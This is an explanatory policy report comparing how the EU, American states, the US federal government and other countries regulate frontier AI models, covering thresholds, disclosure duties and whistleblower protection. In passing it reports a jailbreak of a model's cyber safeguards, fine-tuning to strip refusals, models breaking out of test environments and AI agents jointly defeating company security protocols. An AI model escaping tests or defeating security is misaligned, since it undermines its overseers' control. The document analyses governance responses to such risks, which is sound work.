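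Illinois's SB 315 imposes the same core duty from the start of 2027. It also requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to the Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam. Tam describes a narrower approach in Connecticut, based on internal channels for reporting risks and whistleblower protection. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts resemble the three enacted laws, but CSIS found that both were at earlier stages in mid-2026.

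All the frameworks CSIS compared include four measures: a safety framework, its publication (often in redacted form), risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differ in how strongly they require mitigation. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to reduce systemic risk regardless of what its own plan says, while in California the strength of that duty depends on the developer's plan.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

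Japan's AI Promotion Act requires companies that use or develop AI to cooperate with government measures, but it sets no penalty for refusing. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then give guidance or advice. The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in 2024, recommend risk assessment before release. In the invented case, Japanese officials could ask the developer to delay the release, and Japan's AI Safety Institute could offer to help test the model, but the developer could refuse both.

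The United Kingdom has no general law requiring developers to test a frontier model or tell anyone about it. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a private member's bill in March 2025 that would have created an AI authority, but it lacked government backing.

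The AI Security Institute tests models before release if the developer agrees. This can improve safety more than a weak legal duty, because the institute's researchers can find a flaw while the company still has time to fix it. The water-plant model would be an obvious candidate. But even if the institute found a way around the safeguards, the company could still release the model on schedule, and it could stop sharing models if the findings became inconvenient.

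### The voluntary American framework of June 2026

The US federal government also depends on developers' consent, under rules that it has kept largely secret. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the National Security Agency decides using classified tests. The developer can then give the government up to 30 days of early access. Officials and the developer together choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next, so that companies running critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems before attackers get it.

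The length of the window was the main point of dispute. An early draft allowed 90 days, while technology companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the final figure as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. It also reports that the order contains no criteria for selecting trusted partners. The missing criteria matter for competition as well as security, because a company that gains early access could have an advantage over its competitors.

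The framework measures only cyber capabilities. It suits the water-plant model, but a model would not qualify for giving expert help with a pathogen. Officials who discovered a serious danger on the twentieth day could only ask the developer to wait. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called the order a step in the right direction but told Geo News that the government needs the power to block unacceptably dangerous releases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the order "gets the balance right".

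Agencies had 60 days to complete the framework. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also declined to disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). There is good reason to keep the tests classified, since they could show attackers what to look for. But it is hard to see why the public cannot know which companies take part, and without that information outsiders cannot judge whether voluntary participation works.

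### The export directive of 12 June 2026

The president signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing under its framework. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required licences for two models outside that framework.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a limited group. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

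US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". The rule therefore covered a German engineer in San Francisco without permanent residency, as well as a customer in Berlin. It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity tasks. The company called the problem narrow and argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but its point is fair. Testers regularly find some way around a model's safeguards, so a rule that withdrew a model after any jailbreak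 would leave few on the market.

The government eased the restriction two weeks later, in a second letter dated 26 June. The letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It made no exemption for Fable 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

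#### The legal basis

Mondaq reports that the first letter relied on two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

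Both powers predate models that answer questions over the internet. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that export law has long covered software and usually governs the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another. When a customer in Paris sends a question to a model in Virginia, the model stays in Virginia and only the answer crosses the border. The department had to treat access as an export for its order to work. Mondaq calls that interpretation novel. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

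#### Intervention without a preemptive statute

A government can evidently take a model off the market quickly even without frontier AI legislation, since Anthropic disabled the models on the day of the letter. A procedure with hearings and draft findings could have come too late if a foreign intelligence service had been about to use a jailbreak against American hospitals.

However, this power is poorly suited to the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one, but the order restricted access by nationality. It stopped American users only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign ones. A company with reliable identity checks could have kept selling to every US citizen, including dangerous ones. The military intelligence ground would also be hard to apply to many of the harms that state laws address, such as a domestic extremist seeking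 help with a pathogen. And the department has little power over a Chinese developer that releases its model from China.

Another weakness is that the letter arrived after Fable 5 had reached the public, so businesses that had built it into their software lost the service overnight. The intervention was reactive because a reported flaw triggered it, even though no harm was publicly known. A duty to test the safeguards before release might have exposed the flaw while only Anthropic's staff had access, but it might also have missed it, since Anthropic presumably tested the model too.

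Hoefer's main concern is how such decisions accumulate. Hoefer expects each one to serve as a precedent, until together they work like a rule that nobody set out to write. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft, affected parties comment, and the final rule applies to everyone. Here, one company received a private letter, and other developers had to guess what would bring them the same treatment. The facts also remained in dispute. One security researcher who saw the work behind the report described it as defensive research, while a single-source report suggested that officials were also worried about access to Mythos by a group linked to China.

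The effect on other companies appeared within two weeks. On 26 June another developer announced that it had shown the government what its new models could do and, at the government's request, was limiting their first release to a small group of trusted partners. The voluntary framework did not yet exist. The developer may have agreed because it thought the request sensible, and it described the restriction as a short-term step towards wider availability. But it also knew what had just happened to Anthropic, and a company is more likely to accept a request when the government has recently shown that it can issue an order.

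No US federal rule requires the developer of the water-plant model to do anything before release. If officials hear about the attack code and become alarmed, they might do nothing, ask for a delay or demand an export licence, so the developer can't predict their response. A European developer has more work to do before release but has a better idea of what the regulator expects.

### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

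After several companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments, the White House turned to a joint promise. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page accord that commits each company to four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

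- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so it is broader than the June framework. The company must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

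On paper, the accord demands more than SB 53, which doesn't require an outside auditor. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. The accord also creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Under the accord, the developer of the water-plant model would have to find the weakness in its safeguards, report it to the board committee and repair it before release. Releasing the model without taking these steps would break the developer's commitment but would not be illegal.

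The signatories accepted that it may make sense to write the steps into law over time. Tam notes that Congress has several bipartisan bills with mandatory audits, evaluations before deployment or ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had passed by late November 2026. Congress could use the accord as a first draft of legislation or as a reason to wait.

### California's proposals of 18 November 2026

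Under California's proposed changes, the state would set a standard for the precautions that developers now choose themselves. Newsom ordered the review in September through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its preamble cites apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents working, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols.

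California's proposal would start with baseline standards for every large developer. Licensed private bodies, called independent verification organizations, would turn the standards into tests, examine models throughout development and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Part of the groundwork became law in September, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for these organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

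The most forceful proposal would allow emergency shutdowns. UA.News reports that officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had "compelling evidence" that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were at serious risk of losing control of the system. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened. CalMatters describes the power as a response to companies that refuse to contain a system themselves.

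These limits address several objections to the export directive. California would have to apply a stated test, the company could go to court, and the order would concern the danger regardless of users' nationality. Much would still depend on what counts as "compelling evidence". If officials waited for proof of imminent catastrophe, they might act too late, but a looser reading could let them halt a widely used product on a suspicion.

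Even this plan is not a licensing system. The governor's summary lists mandatory independent testing before and during deployment, but not state approval for each release. The water-plant model might fail California's baseline standard, which would make its release unlawful. The shutdown power would apply only if the threat were imminent and catastrophic, and a 5% failure rate alone might not prove that.

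Besides capping recursive self-improvement, the proposals would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Both measures would extend regulation to internal work that may never lead to a public release. A rule tied to release cannot cover a model that a developer uses only to build the next one, although the EU Code and SB 53 already partly address such internal risks.

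California's shutdown power and baseline standards remain proposals until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), which draws on material supplied by Newsom's office. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, wants Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

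### Duties and powers compared

The table runs roughly from the most demanding regime to the least, with California's proposals last, and shows the position in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Duty before release | Legal force | Power to block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessment and filing for public generative AI services, mainly about content | Binding administrative measures since August 2023 | Yes: a public service cannot lawfully launch without completing the filing |
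| European Union | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model | Binding regulation; duties since August 2025; the Code of Practice is optional | No prior approval; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| South Korea | Identify, assess and mitigate risks; set up a risk management system | Binding statute and decree since January 2026 | No prior approval; the ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
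| California | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Binding statute since January 2026 | No |
| New York | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Statute, effective 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Statute, effective at the start of 2027; annual audits from 2028 | No |
| US federal government | None; developers may offer models for review and have promised internal and outside checks | Voluntary framework and accord | No general power; an export licence requirement led to the withdrawal of two models in June 2026 |
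| United Kingdom | None; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | Voluntary | No |
| Japan | Cooperate with government measures; guidelines recommend risk assessment | Statute without penalties, plus guidance | No |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Meet state standards and undergo independent testing | Not law | No approval step in the governor's summary; emergency shutdown of dangerous models |

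## Which models and companies the rules cover

A developer has these duties only if its model meets a law's definition. In three American states, the heavier duties also depend on the developer's revenue. A model can be in the European Union's strictest class even if no American state law covers it.

### Four ways to draw the line

Legislators most often start with training compute when deciding which models to cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose and carries lighter duties on documentation and copyright. California sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education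 (RAISE) Act* uses the same figure, and so does Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. South Korea's decree also sets 10^26, with further conditions. A compute threshold misses small models that are dangerous because of their training data or the tools they can use.

The three states also use revenue, classifying a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York's original act defined large developers by compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the 2026 amendment switched to revenue. The revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heavier duties, along with any laboratory that has raised billions from investors but doesn't sell anything yet.

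Designation lets an authority bring an individual model under the rules. The European Commission can place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This can cover a dangerous small model, but only after officials learn of it. Developers also can't be sure in advance whether the extra duties will apply to them. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included a weaker measure, which the final act omits. The attorney general would have reported to the legislature on dangerous smaller developers, but covering them would have required another law, according to CSIS.

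The last approach is to base rules on what a model can do or how people use it. The voluntary US federal framework covers only cyber capabilities, not biological ones. China has no compute threshold, so a small public chatbot can require a filing there while a huge model used only inside a company does not. Rules about use are also common in countries without a frontier developer. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that prohibitions there address uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities.

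### Two models and the thresholds

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token is enough to place most models. Take one with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, and another with 1 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The 200-billion-parameter model is well above the EU's threshold but reaches only about a quarter of the American one. Its developer must notify the Commission, but SB 53 doesn't require even a basic transparency report for it. The trillion-parameter model is above both thresholds.

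A model's total parameter count can overstate its training compute, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

The formula also covers only the main training run, whereas SB 53 counts fine-tuning too and, as the text reproduced by AGORA specifies, reinforcement learning (training in which the model earns rewards for good results). If the main run uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^25, the model passes SB 53's threshold during the second stage. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages. The EU also counts compute cumulatively. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the original developer's later changes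 are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model.

A model that crosses the EU threshold is presumed to have the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the developer can contest this in its notification. If the Commission agrees with the developer, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer that waits for the answer before doing any safety work risks breaching them.

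Counts of models above these thresholds are rough. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers have mostly not published the training compute of closed 2026 models. Schwab and colleagues put France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below the SB 53 threshold as of 30 July 2026, also based on outside estimates. Epoch had identified at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that may be above it, according to The Stack's undated article *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

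### How revenue changes the duties

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model earned $300 million last year. It would be a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large one. If it had earned $2 billion, it would have several more duties for the same model. The table shows how the rules apply once all three state laws are fully in force.

| Duty | Revenue of $300 million | Revenue of $2 billion |
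|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report at release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
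| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee or a share of the regulator's costs | No | Yes, in New York and Illinois |
| Undergo an annual compliance audit | No | Yes, in Illinois |
| Meet the EU's systemic-risk duties | Yes | Yes |

The basic report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A developer with $300 million in revenue therefore has to publish these details but not whether it tested the model for help with biological weapons. The same model is equally dangerous whatever its developer's revenue. The legislature chose the revenue threshold to protect smaller companies, and acknowledged in SB 53's preamble that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

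The revenue test counts affiliates, so a start-up with $300 million in revenue is large if a company with $2 billion controls it. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue jumps from $300 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 doesn't become large until 2029. That delay can matter because frontier companies can grow quickly.

New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models.

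### Distilled models

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Training a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below every frontier threshold, but the student may come close to the teacher's abilities. Curl (2025) warns in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that a developer could use distillation to bypass SB 53.

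A company that trains both the teacher and the student only partly avoids SB 53. Training a teacher with more than 10^26 FLOP makes the company a frontier developer, even if it never releases the teacher. But the student needs no transparency report, and the company's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. If another company trains the student on the teacher's answers, SB 53 may not apply to that company at all.

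Curl suggests adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. This would close the gap in theory, but a company that distils someone else's model may not know the teacher's total. New York's legislators tried a separate category for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, then dropped it. CSIS points out that naming one technique wouldn't help if another way of making small, powerful models appeared. A pending Michigan bill avoids that problem by basing coverage on spending, whatever the technique. It would cover a model that cost over $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. The Commission could use its power of designation to cover small, powerful models however they are made.

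### Open-weight models that others modify

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change, must still meet the main duties. SB 53's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, and the EU's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or one-third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk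 duties, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)).

The test measures the compute used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to danger here. Retraining the 200-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of harmful examples would take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a sixty-thousandth of the threshold. That might be enough to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, but the modifier would not become a provider.

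SB 53 has no such test, and Curl thinks it may cover too much. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, and Qwen's original training compute counted towards Airbnb's total, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer. It might not know this, because Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute. But if the original training didn't count, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer near-frontier models with little oversight. Curl would count all the compute and cover only companies with a substantial AI development business.

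Airbnb has a better defence under the statute than Curl allows. The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and Airbnb would have done only the fine-tuning. On that reading, Airbnb would not count as a frontier developer, but the statute still has a gap for companies that build on open-weight models.

### Internal models and models in training

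If the developer of the trillion-parameter model never sells it and uses it only to write code and design its successor, SB 53 still treats the company as a frontier developer, because that status depends on training a model. The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because that duty applies only when a developer deploys a model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, and access given mainly for developing or evaluating it doesn't count. If the company has $2 billion in revenue, it must address internal use in its safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks, by default every three months, but neither duty applies if it has $300 million.

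The EU's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, a phrase the Commission interprets broadly. It includes internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that a company uses internally to run its customer service would qualify. It is less clear whether a model used only for research on its successor would, and the agent incidents of 2026 made this a practical question.

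Both systems can cover a model before it is finished. Under SB 53, a person who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough compute is already a frontier developer. The EU's two-week notification period can also start during this time. The 200-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 FLOP about 42% of the way through its main run, but the developer could calculate that from its training plan and so would have to notify earlier.

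### Whether compute still tracks capability

As algorithms become more efficient, a fixed compute threshold can miss models as capable as those legislators meant to cover. Algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model four years later with only 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53 would not cover the new model.

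Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 training operations by 2027, and over 200 by 2030. Many of those will no longer be near the frontier, so the threshold can cover too many models while still missing some that are at the frontier.

Agents add another difficulty, because what they can do depends partly on their tools and permissions. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* for criteria based on autonomy, deployment context and tool use. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The worm is good evidence that models below the thresholds can be dangerous. But a law that covered every model able to run on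 a local machine would apply to a vast number of developers, most of them harmless.

The main argument for using compute is still that developers can estimate it in advance. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third, since outsiders mostly have to rely on estimates. The EU treats its compute threshold as a presumption that developers can contest, and it can also designate smaller models. This approach deals with more of the problems with compute than a fixed threshold can, but it leaves developers less certain about whether the rules apply to them.

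### How the lines can change

The Commission must adjust the EU threshold when technology makes that necessary, and can do so without a new act of the European Parliament. South Korea's government can amend its decree.

In the American states, only legislatures can change the definitions of which models and companies are covered. California's Department of Technology must review that state's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. It stopped taking public input for its first review on 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The report is due by 1 January 2027, and as of August 2026 the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no report as filed. The department must align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes,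 so a federal frontier AI law could lead to changes in California's definitions even if it didn't override the state's act.

New York's new AI office will publish recommended updates each year from 2028. Its parent department has broad rulemaking power under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but the 10^26 figure is in the statute itself. The version of the Illinois bill published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for similar recommendations from 2029. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026. If efficiency keeps doubling every 16 months, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 FLOP at that time will need only about a quarter as much by early 2029.

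## What companies must publish or file about their models

A developer covered by these laws may have to give information to the public, to a regulator that keeps it confidential, and to businesses that build products on its model. Some laws also protect employees who tell the authorities what the company has left out.

Researchers and journalists can use disclosures to compare companies and notice when one weakens a promise, but a company can't safely show them details that would help an attacker. A regulator can see those details, though this only helps if someone there understands them. Business customers need to know a model's limits so they can add their own protections. Employees can often tell whether the published documents are true.

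The public might learn that the invented model, which wrote attack code for water treatment plants, has advanced hacking skills. The regulator might get the reported figure that safeguards blocked 95% of requests for such code, and the test behind it. A firm that sells software to waterworks might learn that it should not connect the model to control equipment. An employee might reveal that the safeguards had blocked only 80% of the requests.

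### Documents for the public

California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Illinois's framework requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of its act takes effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The three statutes list the same ten topics. Besides risk thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use, a framework must cover the company's use of outside evaluators, its response to incidents, its internal governance and what would lead it to revise the framework. The one difference in wording is that SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, whereas the final text published by the New York State Senate requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A framework of general principles might therefore be enough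 in California but not in New York. New York's AI office can also write rules to settle the point, while SB 53 gives no agency general power to specify what a framework must contain.

The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, and large developers must also state in it the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include the report in the system card they customarily publish with a new model, so the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. Illinois requires large developers' risk summaries to be machine-readable, which makes it easier for researchers to compare many reports.

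Developers partly control how often they report, because they explain in their own frameworks when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. If an update made the water-plant model much better at hacking but didn't meet the company's criteria, the company could argue that it didn't have to publish a new report.

The European Union instead requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 53 of the AI Act sets this duty, and the summary must follow a template that the Commission issued in July 2025, which covers the main data sets and the most heavily used web domains. A newspaper publisher can use the summary to check whether its site was a major source, but not to find out whether the model can help with a cyberattack. The EU requires less public disclosure about safety than California does. Signatories of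 the Code of Practice publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Confidential filings

The EU's AI Office receives more information than any American state does. Signatories send it their unredacted frameworks and model reports. Every developer of a model with systemic risk must also keep technical documentation ready for the office to request. This documentation covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing power, energy consumption and testing. The office can therefore request training compute figures that outsiders have to estimate.

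The three states keep the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use confidential. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York the AI office must agree to the change. The New York office's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review.

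The statutes require a summary of "any assessment" of these risks but do not specify how often a company must assess them or what the summary must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of information: the model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safety measures and who is responsible for oversight. A summary covering these categories might show that 200 of the company's own engineers could use a version of the water-plant model that has no safeguards. A report on the public version would miss this risk.

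New York also requires large developers to register. They must file a disclosure statement by 1 January 2027 through a portal that the state has already opened, The Paypers reports. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The office only records who the company is, without judging the model, and publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Illinois has a similar requirement, but companies must renew every year instead of every two years.

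In China, companies file with the regulator before launch, and the public sees little more than the name of the service, its operator and its filing number. Under the Interim Measures, companies must also explain the source, size and type of their training data to officials who inspect them, and the officials must keep trade secrets confidential. South Korean developers that send their risk-management results to the science ministry must also tell users when a product relies on generative AI, but they don't have to publish a safety framework.

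Neither Japan's AI Promotion Act nor British law requires companies to publish or file information about their models. Companies in Japan can answer a voluntary questionnaire under the G7's Hiroshima Process, and the OECD publishes the answers.

### Information for business customers

Only the EU separately requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose information to companies that build on them. The developer must give these companies documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations, the formats and maximum length of its inputs, its licence and the technical means of integrating it. Under the Code, a signatory normally has 14 days to answer a customer's request for further information.

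Under the American state laws, business customers get only the public report. It covers intended uses and restrictions, which may be enough for a company that makes a writing tool. A company building a maintenance assistant for waterworks would want to know much more, including how often the safeguards fail. A large customer could demand this information in its contract, but a small one probably couldn't.

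The table compares the main documents by who receives them.

| Document | Where required | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California; New York from January 2027; Illinois from January 2028 | Public |
| Safety framework and model report | EU, for signatories of the Code | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Transparency report at release | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Public |
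| Training-data summary | EU | Public |
| Technical documentation | EU | AI Office on request; a separate version for business customers |
| Summary of risks from internal use | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | State office, in confidence |
| Disclosure statement | New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | State office; the list of filers is public |
| Security assessment | China | Provincial and national regulators |
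| Results of risk management | South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT |

### Redactions and false statements

The three state laws let a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

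The developer of the water-plant model could reasonably remove the names of the control systems that the model attacked. It is less clear whether it could justify removing the 95% figure. The company could claim that publishing the figure would encourage attackers to keep trying, but it might just want to avoid embarrassment. California has no routine procedure for checking the real reason, since SB 53 doesn't require the company to file an unredacted framework with the state. In Illinois, the annual auditor will see the full version from 2028. New York's act mentions a possible future rule requiring developers to send their frameworks to its AI office. In the EU, this is hardly a problem for signatories, because the AI Office gets the full text.

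In all three states, a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a civil violation even if nobody is harmed, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones in New York's law and in the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces. To fine a smaller developer for misleading the public, the attorney general would need another legal basis, such as general consumer protection law.

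The European Commission can fine a company that answers one of its information requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In China, a company that uses false materials to obtain its algorithm filing can lose the filing and, in serious cases, face a fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

### Employees who speak to authorities

Whistleblower protection matters because insiders may be the only people who can compare a company's documents with its conduct. SB 53 bars a developer from preventing or punishing employees' reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These provisions do not protect reports to journalists.

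Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous employee reports. They must update each employee who makes a report monthly on the investigation and show the reports to directors every quarter, except any director the employee accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee can also ask for an immediate court order and recover legal fees.

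SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If an engineer in the payments team discovers that colleagues changed test results before publication, California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting to the authorities that the company broke SB 53. But if the same engineer reports a serious danger that breaks no law, SB 53's extra protection doesn't apply. This gap is odd because the covered employees are also the ones the company can most easily watch.

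Illinois largely copies California's rules and also lets employees report to its emergency management agency. The final text of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. CSIS found that, among the frameworks it compared, only RAISE and the voluntary Seoul commitments lacked whistleblower provisions. New York's general labour law still protects employees who report legal violations or substantial and specific dangers to public safety. But companies don't have to set up an anonymous channel for reporting AI risks, which might have revealed problems before employees felt forced to go to the state.

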